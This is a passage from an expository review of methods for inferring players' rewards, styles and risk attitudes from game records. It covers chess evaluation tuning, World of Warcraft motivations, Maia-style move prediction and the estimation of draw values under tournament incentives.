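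The winning rate matters because a weaker program might defend more often without preferring defense. It might miss chances to attack, or get into trouble and have to defend. These explanations are less plausible for a program that plays about evenly with the original, but they remain possible, since a program could become better at defending and worse at attacking by amounts that cancel out.

The result fits the earlier finding that quite different piece values can explain experts' moves about equally well. Evaluation functions of similar strength seem able to differ in style. Pooling moves by style may also have helped, since fitting each grandmaster's games separately with a one-ply search had failed to reproduce individual styles.

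However, Omori and Kaneko built a known style into a program and did not try to infer an unknown one from its games. The program also uses the adjusted weights to estimate who is winning, so if it defends more, it may only be overestimating what defence achieves.

### Five motives in World of Warcraft

Wang and colleagues inferred rewards from human play in World of Warcraft, a game with no single way to win. Players explore a large world, fight monsters, gain levels and join teams called guilds. The researchers used three years of records from one server, which logged the locations of more than 70,000 players every ten minutes. They treated each player's choice to stay in a zone or move to another as an action. They started from a psychological theory that lists ten motivations and turned five of them into reward features.

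| Motivation | How the researchers measured it | Fitted weight, all players |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones that involve teamwork | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of recent play and number of days played in a row | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to areas for fighting other players | 0.10 |

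For each motivation i, a neural network first estimated from the records the action values Qᵢ of a player who cared about nothing else. A linear program then chose weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to one, to minimise the total shortfall of the recorded actions:

Σ max(0, best alternative's Σ wᵢQᵢ − chosen action's Σ wᵢQᵢ).

The outer sum runs over all recorded choices. An action adds nothing to it if no alternative scores higher, so the method allows for mistakes but gives larger ones more weight.

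The researchers compared groups they had defined in advance. Players below level 50 had a higher weight on advancement than those above it. Among character classes, Warriors put more weight on advancement, and Priests, whose spells mostly help teammates, put more on relationships. Guild members had higher weights on teamwork and relationships than other players. These patterns agree with earlier studies of the game, but some could reflect opportunity rather than preference, since a player at the maximum level cannot advance any further.

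The weights are also hard to interpret as shares of a player's motivation, because they depend on the units used to measure each motivation. If the researchers had measured one motivation on a scale with much smaller numbers than the others, its shortfalls would have been tiny, and the linear program would have given it nearly all the weight.

Adding up the separate action values causes another problem, because each is calculated as if the player pursued a single motivation from then on. Suppose a player who cares equally about advancement and teamwork can visit a zone that offers one unit of either but not both, or a zone that offers 0.6 of each. With weights of one half, the first zone is worth 0.5 and the second 0.6, but the weighted sum of the separate values for the first zone is 1. Wang and colleagues recomputed the action values for the combined reward before predicting players' moves,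 but they got the weights from these sums.

To validate the weights, the researchers tested how well they predicted players' next actions:

| Method | Actions predicted |
|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 56.5% |
| Fitted weights with small random changes | 52.5% |
| Large-margin Q-learning, which fits action values directly | 47.2% |
| Advancement only | 45.9% |
| Direct imitation by a classifier | 31.0% |
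| Fitted weights, with a linear function instead of a neural network | 29.5% |

The drop to 45.9% suggests that players care about more than levelling up. The large lead over imitation is less convincing. Without the neural network, the reward-based method did slightly worse than the classifier, so the network may account for much of the lead. The comparison also leaves out a rule that always predicts the player will stay put, which might do well when the records are only ten minutes apart.

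Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish intention from poor play. Some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without gaining levels quickly. They may enjoy the quests, or they may not know a faster way to advance.

### Predicting moves without a reward

Imitation has become much more accurate since then, particularly in chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves without searching ahead. Each network learned from online games by players in one rating band and predicted moves most accurately for players near that band. In contrast, versions of Stockfish that searched deeper generally predicted even weak players' moves better than shallower versions did, so people do not simply play like an engine with less lookahead.

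*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Maia with its successors on 884,049 positions from fast online games, excluding opening moves and moves made in severe time trouble. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, Allie, a model that also uses search, predicted 55.9%, and the new Maia-3 predicted 57.1%. No model could reach 100%, because the same person may play different moves in the same position. Maia-3 also predicted much better when it received the previous seven positions as well as the current one, presumably because people follow plans. An IRL model that conditions only on the current position could not use this information.

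These models account for a player's rating but not for the player's identity. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained a separate copy of Maia on the games of each of 400 online players. The resulting models predicted the players' moves with an accuracy 4 to 5 percentage points higher than that of the Maia model for the nearest rating. The method needed about 5,000 games per player, and with only 1,000 the individual models did worse than Maia.

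Later methods share information between players. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) represents each of 47,864 players with a style vector of 256 numbers, which sets how strongly the player's model uses each skill in a shared, learned set. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) starts a new player's vector from those of similar players with many recorded games, so 20 games from the new player are enough to improve predictions.

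Results for the strongest players are more modest. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted vectors for 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer and Kasparov. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) studied online players rated above 3000, adjusting Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations of the most likely moves. Each row of the table compares two models on the same players, but results cannot be compared across rows because the tests used different positions.

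| Players | Moves predicted without knowing the player | Moves predicted knowing the player |
|---|---|---|
| Online players with at least 40,000 games (McIlroy-Young and colleagues) | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| 47,864 online players (Omi and colleagues) | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Online players with 20 known games (Tang and colleagues) | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| 16 leading players of the past (Sogliuzzo and colleagues) | 45.0% | 45.5% |
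| Blitz players rated above 3000, with engine evaluations (Carlson) | 66.1% | 66.3% |

Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move prediction is a poor measure of style, because it penalises a model for any natural variation in a player's choices. They instead compared the overall distribution of board changes that a player and a model produce, on a scale where 0 means identical. Adding a search to the individual models cut the share of moves they predicted correctly to 26.3%, but reduced the average distance from 0.141 to 0.101. That only matches the distance between the two most similar players. The researchers caution that search may have reduced the distance by smoothing the distribution, without making the model more like the player.

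### What makes a player recognisable

A player can be easy to identify from their games even if most of their moves are what anyone of their rating would play. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested all 400 individual models on 100 games by an unnamed player, the model that predicted the most moves correctly belonged to that player 98% of the time. Small differences in accuracy add up over many games. Across 3,000 moves, a model that is right 55% of the time makes about 150 more correct predictions than one that is right 50% of the time, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27.

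Much of the evidence about identity comes from openings. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to identify players directly. The network picked the right player out of 2,844 in 98% of cases, but a simple comparison of the first five moves was right in 93%. Without the moves before move 15, the network was still right in 86% of cases, so memorised openings can't fully explain its accuracy.

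The opening still affects the later play. The network's descriptions of strong players clustered by their favourite first moves, although it was given only their games from move 15 onwards. The researchers also split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the network's descriptions of one player's two sets of games differed as much as its descriptions of two different players' games. The network may therefore recognise players largely by the kinds of positions they reach, rather than by how they choose moves in those positions.

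Modeling each player can get around this problem, because an experimenter can put all the models in the same positions. Omi and colleagues compared the moves of five players' models in about 131,000 positions, using Stockfish's measures of features such as danger to the king and use of the bishop pair. The players' profiles differed widely. Style vectors trained on separate parts of one player's games were much more alike than those of different players. This comes close to the definition of style as a stable difference in similar positions, although a model's predictions may be poor in positions unlike those its player has met.

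Omi and colleagues also changed players' styles. They averaged the vectors of players whose moves scored unusually high on king danger, subtracted the average vector of all players, and added the difference to the vectors of 2,000 randomly chosen players. The modified models' moves scored higher on king danger, while other features changed only modestly. Because the score describes only the moves, it doesn't reveal the player's reasons for them.

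Differences in overall skill don't explain most of the variation among amateurs. The identification network was right 92.6% of the time among players rated close to 1900. Carlson likewise found that a player's style vector explained only 12% to 16% of the variation in ratings. But two players with the same rating can have different weaknesses. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players using only moves that lowered their chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, accuracy rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Some of these moves may reflect a taste for risky play, but many are probably just mistakes that the player tends to make.

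Among the strongest players, skill may account for much of their apparent individuality. The identification network recognised only 31% of high-ranked players, but it had been trained on amateurs. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) links the weaker results for high-ranked players to their more uniform behaviour. In Carlson's test on blitz games, engine evaluations raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%, and knowing the player added another 0.2 points. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Without them, an analyst might have mistaken good calculation for a preference for safe moves.

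For famous players of the past, era is a further confounder. Sogliuzzo and colleagues found that several players from similar eras resembled each other, and they warn that changes in opening theory may explain some of the differences they measured. A player may never have chosen a modern defence because it was not yet known, rather than because they disliked it.

### When imitation is enough

There is a strong case that imitation is the better tool for prediction. It doesn't require the analyst to choose reward features, assume a search depth or decide which moves are mistakes. A coach who wants to know where a student will go wrong needs accurate predictions of the student's moves, which Maia's successors provide without revealing what the student wants.

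Imitation can also carry over to opponents who were not in the training games. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, without training on any games they had played against each other. The models then played each other, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the players. One method reproduced the players' openings much better than a general model of elite play did. Of the 40,320 ways to match the eight models to the eight names, the correct one gave the closest fit. This method hardly improved the predicted shares of wins, draws and losses. Another method improved those predictions more clearly than it improved the openings. The rules were the same throughout, so the experiment does not test how the players would respond if they were playing for something different.

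The main argument for inferring a reward is that it helps predict how players will respond to such changes. Take the player who attacks as if attacking were worth 8.5 percentage points of winning chance, and suppose the organisers double the prize for a win. If the player attacks for enjoyment, and enjoys it as much as before, they will give up only about 4 points of winning chance for it, but if they attack because they overestimate attacks, they will still give up 8.5. An imitation model trained on games with the old prize would predict no change in either case, and could learn the difference only from games with various prizes.

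A reward alone would not predict the new moves either, because the analyst also needs to know how the player will search and evaluate positions under the new rules. Someone who learns a chess variant brings habits from ordinary chess, some of which will be wrong. In the first games, an imitation model that copies those habits might predict the player's moves better than the correct reward combined with perfect planning.

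Only the World of Warcraft study covers a real change of rules, and its result is not encouraging for the reward approach. A November 2008 update raised the maximum level from 70 to 80 and introduced a character class, the Death Knight. The fitted weights on advancement and competition then rose sharply. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a change in motivation, but players at level 70 may have wanted to advance all along but been unable to. If the weights measured stable preferences, the same weights should have predicted the rush to level 80 once the model included the new rules. The researchers did not test this, and doing so would have been difficult because their method estimates action values from past play, and nobody had yet played beyond level 70.

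Imitation could also be a first step towards inferring a reward. A model of an individual player can estimate how often that player would choose each move, even in a position that occurs only once in their games. The analyst could then give the model pairs of positions that differ in how much an attack lowers the chance of winning, and find how large the drop must be before the model no longer predicts an attack. This would measure the trade-off, but would not show whether the player enjoys attacking or misjudges the positions. The analyst would first have to check the model's probabilities against the player's real choices, because a model trained on thousands of people's games may fill gaps in one player's record with what similar players do.

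## Estimating risk attitudes from human games

A taste for risk is easier to define in chess than a taste for attack, because a game has only three results, while an analyst has to decide which moves count as attacking. If a player judges moves by expected utility, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the only number to estimate is d, the value of a draw. A player with d = 0.6 would be indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses. A player is risk-averse if d is above the usual 0.5 and risk-seeking if it is below.

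Let m be a move's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, and D its chance of a draw. The chance of winning is then m − D/2, and the move's utility is

U = m − D/2 + dD = m + (d − 0.5)D.

Risk attitude is therefore the rate at which a player would trade expected score for draws. At d = 0.6, a player would give up one percentage point of expected score to raise the probability of a draw by ten percentage points.

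### Fitting the draw value

In the earlier example, the quiet move (A) wins 20% of the time and draws 70%, while the sharp move (B) wins 50% and draws 10%. Both have an expected score of 0.55, so A's utility exceeds B's by 0.6(d − 0.5). If a Boltzmann-rational player chooses A 73% of the time, the log odds of that choice are about 1, so 0.6β(d − 0.5) ≈ 1. As before, β and d trade off, so a player with β = 10 and d = 0.67 fits this record as well as one with β = 20 and d = 0.58.

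Choices without draws can settle β. If one move wins 60% of the time and the other 50%, the player chooses the better move 73% of the time if β = 10 and 88% if β = 20. Combining the two kinds of choice gives

d = 0.5 + (log odds of choosing A) / (6 × log odds of choosing the better move).

With a hundred choices of each kind, and 73% in both, sampling error still leaves a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 0.77.

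The estimate also depends on the assumed chances of each result. An error of 0.02 in the difference in expected score changes the inferred d by 0.02/0.6, or about 0.03. If the two moves' draw rates differed by 10 percentage points instead of 60, the same error would change d by 0.2.

Draw offers are a good test of risk attitudes because accepting one makes a draw certain. If a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw d, a player who expects to win 30% of the time, draw 50% and lose 20% by playing on should accept only if d > 0.3 + 0.5d, which means d > 0.6. However, game records rarely show the offers that players refused.

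### Risk in the choice of opening

The main studies of risk in chess records label some choices as riskier than others and compare how often different players make them. They do not fit a draw value or any other utility.

In *Strategic Behavior across Gender*, Gerdes and Gränsmark (2010) asked eight strong chess players to label each of 500 standard opening categories as solid or aggressive, separately for White and Black. They accepted a label if at least six of the eight agreed, and applied the labels to 1.4 million games by about 15,000 expert players from 1997 to 2007. After controlling for age, rating, region and number of games, they found that women were 2 percentage points more likely than men to choose a solid opening and 2 points less likely to choose an aggressive one.

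Men were also about 1.3 percentage points less likely to play a solid opening against a woman than against a man. This held when the researchers compared each man only with himself and controlled for the opponent's strategy and the rating points at stake. They call the change irrational because men who played solidly against women were 1.5 percentage points more likely to win, excluding draws.

But leaving out draws biases the comparison. In the example above, the quiet move wins 67% of decisive games and the sharp move 56%, although their expected scores are equal. This bias makes solid openings look better when the player is the favourite, as men often were against women, whose ratings averaged about 100 points lower. The bias does not readily explain why Gerdes and Gränsmark found an even larger effect when women played each other.

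*Risk taking in adversarial situations* (Chassy and Gobet, 2015) defines risk by game results instead of expert opinion. In a database of 1.5 million games, the standard deviation of the result was 41.5% when White began with the king's pawn and 40.0% with the queen's pawn, so the paper classifies the king's pawn as risky. The variance of a chess result is m(1 − m) − D/4, where m is the mean score and D is the proportion of draws. If the two openings score equally well, the difference in risk therefore means only that the king's pawn leads to about 4.6 percentage points fewer draws.

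Chassy and Gobet compared 667,599 games by experts from countries sorted into 11 cultural groups. The share of games that began with the king's pawn ranged from 42% for Israel to 57% for a group of Buddhist countries, which contributed only 2,060 games. They found no age differences that would explain the pattern, but they did not control for the opponent or for which openings local coaches teach.

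Their later study, *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations* (Chassy and Gobet, 2020), shows how much such a measure differs from a utility. It groups the results of 1.5 million games by whether White began with the king's pawn ("open") or one of three other common first moves ("closed").

| First move | White wins | Draws | White loses | Expected score |
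|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 39.6% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 0.530 |
| Closed | 38.9% | 30.2% | 30.9% | 0.540 |

A player facing exactly these chances should prefer the open game only if d is below 0.20. Yet 54% of the 73,341 games whose first moves were analysed were open. It seems unlikely that most players value a draw at less than a fifth of a win, so many probably choose the king's pawn for other reasons, such as familiarity. The share of open games fell from 57% among players rated 1600–1799 to 52% among those rated 2200–2399, but this difference could also have other causes.

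### Risk in single moves

An opening label gives only one observation per game, and players often choose the opening beforehand. In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) instead calculated the riskiness of each move in more than a billion online games. Their measure is the spread of engine evaluations across the opponent's possible replies, weighted by how often people play each reply. They found that players' risk-taking depended on the state of the game and on the opponent, and that the opponent's effect differed between experts and novices.

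A player with no taste for risk may still choose moves with a large spread of outcomes. Engine evaluations assume the opponent's best reply, so any other reply can only help the player. Suppose two moves each have an expected score of 0.50 after the best reply. After the first, every reply leads to 0.50. After the second, the opponent errs a fifth of the time, raising the player's expected score to 0.80. The second move is worth 0.56 on average, so a player who cares only about the score should choose it.

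Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, measure a move's risk by how much the difficulty of the player's next position depends on the opponent's reply. They trained a neural network on about 100 million moves from games between strong players to predict how many centipawns a strong player would lose through error in any position. The risk is the variance of this prediction across the positions after the opponent's five best replies. In one game from the 2021 World Cup, Black played a much less risky move than the engine's top choice, with a variance of 23 rather than 445.

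Carow and Witzig applied this measure to about 162,000 moves from six World Cups. Moves were about 25% riskier in openings that experts had labelled aggressive for both sides than in those labelled solid for both. The measure and the expert labels therefore partly agree, although both could reflect the type of position rather than the player's taste for risk.

Carow and Witzig also found that players chose moves with about 10% more risk after making a mistake of at least half a pawn. They compared moves within each player's games and controlled for the difficulty of the position and the risk of the alternatives. They interpret the increase as loss aversion, in which people take risks to recover a loss. Being in a worse position explains little of the increase, because a disadvantage of half a pawn was associated with at most 1% more risk.

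A mistake may also upset the player's judgement. *Do mistakes provoke new mistakes* reports that small inaccuracies led top players to play less accurately, while blunders tended to make them more disciplined. An analyst could separate poor judgement from risk-taking by checking how often players choose the better of two equally risky moves before and after a mistake. If only their judgement has suffered, β should fall while d stays the same.

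### Models with a fitted risk parameter

On fourth down in American football, a team has one attempt left to gain the required distance, and the coach must decide whether to try or to kick the ball. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) fits a risk parameter to these decisions in National Football League games from 2014 to 2022. It assumes that coaches choose optimally, but according to some quantile of the next situation's value instead of its average.

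For example, suppose an attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Success gives the team a 60% chance of winning the game, and failure leaves it with a 40% chance. Kicking always leaves a 50% chance. The attempt is better on average, at 52%, but a coach who judges options by the 30th percentile compares 40% with 50% and kicks. The real decisions fitted low quantiles, which indicates caution. But because the model assumes that coaches know the true chances, it would also classify a coach who underestimates the team's chance of success as cautious.

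When a game has many possible scores, a single risk parameter may not be enough to describe a player's risk attitude. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) infers a whole utility function from behaviour. It shows that demonstrations in one environment only partly determine this function, and that demonstrations in several environments reduce the ambiguity.

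Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, infer rewards, risk attitudes and levels of strategic reasoning together. A level-1 player plans against an opponent who merely reacts, and a level-2 player plans against a level-1 opponent. The model of risk is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 to describe how people's choices depart from expected utility. It replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome with

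w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Here γ is a risk parameter, not the discount factor. At γ = 1, probabilities are unchanged. At γ = 0.5, a 10% chance of the better of two outcomes counts as 20%, and a 90% chance as 59%.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It computes the noisy policy of a player at each level, using the current estimates of the reward weights and γ.
2. It goes through each recorded interaction and updates the probability of each level after every move.
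3. It adjusts the weights and γ to make the recorded moves more probable.

Tian and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 simulated interactions in which two agents left a room by different doors while trying not to collide. It identified the agents' levels correctly in 86% and 92% of cases, and they report that it also recovered γ. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a risk-neutral maximum entropy method.

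This comparison does not isolate the benefit of modelling risk, because the risk-neutral method also ignored levels of reasoning. The agents followed the model the algorithm assumed, with β fixed at 1. All rewards were positive, so the test did not cover losses, which prospect theory treats differently from gains.

Distorted probabilities would affect estimates in chess too. Suppose a player values a draw at exactly half a win but weights probabilities with γ = 0.5. An analyst who ignored the weighting and used the two kinds of choice above would infer a draw value of 0.71. Further choices without draws could reveal the error. A player who distorts probabilities will respond more strongly to a rise in winning chances from 5% to 15% than to one from 45% to 55%, whereas an ordinary Boltzmann-rational player will respond equally to both.

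### Standings, ratings and opponents

Tournament rules can change the value of a draw, d, even when a player's attitude to risk stays the same. In the chess World Cup, each match begins with two games, and a tie leads to further games at faster speeds. Suppose a player only wants to advance. In the second game, d is 0 if the player lost the first game, since they must now win, and 1 if they won it. If the first game was a draw, d equals the player's chance of winning the tiebreak. If the match reaches a final game, known as Armageddon, a draw counts as a win for Black.

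To detect a player's taste for risk, an analyst should compare the fitted value of a draw with the value the standings imply. A player who likes safety should have a higher fitted value than the rules justify in many situations, including games that no longer affect the standings. In an ordinary tournament, the analyst would need to simulate the remaining rounds to estimate what each result is worth.

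Wanting rating points does not obviously make a player cautious. After a game, a player's rating changes by K(S − q), where S is the score, q is the score that the rating formula predicted, and K sets the size of the change. The change for a draw is always exactly halfway between the changes for a win and a loss, so a player who maximises their expected rating has d = 0.5 whatever the opponent's strength.

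Ratings can still matter to someone who dislikes losing points more than they like gaining them. With K = 20 and an opponent rated 200 points lower, a player gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 5.2 for a draw or 15.2 for a loss. A player who counts lost points double would have d = 0.57. Someone who needs a certain rating for a title could have a much higher or lower d, depending on whether a draw is enough. Comparing a player's rated and unrated games, or their games just before and after they reach the required rating, would help separate these incentives from a general taste for risk.

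The points at stake seem to have little effect on first moves. In the 2020 study by Chassy and Gobet, players rated 1800–1999 chose the open game 57% of the time against the weakest group, when they would gain about 5 points for a win and lose 15 for a loss. They chose it 56% of the time against the strongest group, when they would gain about 17 points for a win and lose 3 for a loss.

Opponent strength also changes the chances of each result. Against a stronger opponent, the sharp move in the example might win only 30% of the time, draw 10% and lose 60%, while the quiet one might win 10%, draw 65% and lose 25%. The sharp move then scores 0.35 and the quiet one 0.425, so even a player with d = 0.5 should switch to the quiet move. An analyst could test this explanation by estimating the chances separately for each pair of player ratings. If one draw value then fits a player's choices against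 all opponents, the player has adapted to the opponent without valuing draws differently.

### Time pressure

The World Cup's tiebreaks provide a natural experiment on time pressure, because the same players meet again with less time. Carow and Witzig estimated the effect of time pressure from the differences in starting time between stages. Comparing players by how much time they had left could have been misleading, since choosing risky moves may itself use up time. Having one minute less reduced the risk of a move by 0.12%, or by 0.30% in games that the player had to win. The effect remained when they excluded each side's first ten moves, so memorised openings do not explain it.

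The effect is small. Players had 57 minutes left on average in the slow games and 17 in the first tiebreak games, which implies about 5% less risk. Carow and Witzig also point out that players may avoid difficult positions because they will lack the time to handle them later. This would be sensible for a player who cares only about the score.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving players only a few seconds for one move and then restoring their full time. Players who had been saving time for later would no longer need to avoid difficult positions. If they still chose safer moves, having little time to decide must itself make them more cautious. The analyst should also estimate β separately for each time limit, because players are less accurate when they have less time. In the World Cups, players chose the engine's best move 51% of the time in slow games and 45%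 in the fastest ones.

### Changes in opening theory and playing strength

Openings and risk are hard to separate even in experts' descriptions of players. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters*, 68% of the experts said that typical risk management makes professional players recognisable, and 60% named their openings. A player may use a solid opening because a coach taught it or because recent analysis has refuted a sharper one. To separate these influences from the player's attitude to risk, an analyst could compare the moves that players choose after reaching the same position out of the opening in the same year.

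Draw rates can also change over time for reasons unrelated to players' preferences. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million slow tournament games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the Covid pandemic to 28% afterwards, while the distribution of ratings barely changed. The rise was also about four percentage points when they compared games between the same two players with the same colours.

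Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that most players improved because a much stronger free version of Stockfish appeared in September 2020. Stronger players draw more often, so anyone who treated frequent draws as a sign of caution would mistake this improvement for greater risk aversion. Ratings do not rise when all players improve equally, but results after the pandemic resembled earlier results between higher-rated players. For example, players rated 2000 drew about as often after the pandemic as players rated 2144 had before it.

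The study had no move data, so it could not test the two explanations directly. Better play should make players choose the stronger move more often even when both moves are equally likely to lead to a draw, whereas greater caution should affect only choices between moves with different draw rates.

### Misjudged winning chances

A player who avoids a sharp move may simply underestimate it. *Complexity and Choice* tests a theory of such evaluation errors on hundreds of millions of decisions in chess endgames. The data confirmed its predictions about how choices change when the options are harder to evaluate or closer in quality. If sharp positions are harder to evaluate than quiet ones, players' errors will depend on how sharp a move is, and an analyst could mistake these errors for an attitude to risk.

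The analyst may also misjudge the chances. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, used games from the website Lichess in October 2025 to study 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish evaluated as almost exactly equal. After adjusting for the players' ratings, some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about 1.8 percentage points of score. When Park divided the accounts into two groups, a two-point advantage in one group predicted an advantage of about 1.4 points in the other, so most of the pattern was not due to chance.

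An error of 1.8 points would shift the draw value in the quiet-or-sharp example by only 0.03. In the comparison of open and closed games, where the draw rates differ by 3.4 points, the same error could move the threshold from 0.20 to as much as 0.73. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing about a player's draw value from first moves without knowing the chances very precisely. Using average human results would reduce the error but might not remove it, because the players who choose a position may be unusually good at playing it. Park's planned follow-up would address this problem by assigning players to positions at random.

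Gambits show why the source of the estimates matters. In *Gambits*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) report that Stockfish put the side offering the Smith-Morra Gambit 0.32 pawns behind, which their formula converts to a 45% chance of winning against perfect play. They suggest that people play gambits because human opponents often make mistakes, or because the people playing them like positive skewness, a small chance of a large gain.

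A utility for results alone can't represent a separate liking for skewness, because with three possible results, the expected score and the draw rate already determine the whole distribution. Someone who likes skewness for its own sake must also care about how the game unfolds. But if a gambit scores as well as the alternatives between players of the same strength, a player with d = 0.5 has no reason to avoid it, so no special taste is needed to explain the choice.

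If the gambit scores worse, the player may like the risk or may overestimate the gambit. An experimenter could ask players to predict the chances of a win, draw and loss for each move before choosing, and reward accurate predictions. Fitting d to those predictions would show whether their beliefs explain the choice. The experimenter could then tell them the real results from similar games and offer the choice again. A player who had only misjudged the gambit should now avoid it, while one who likes the risk should still be willing to give up some expected score to play it.
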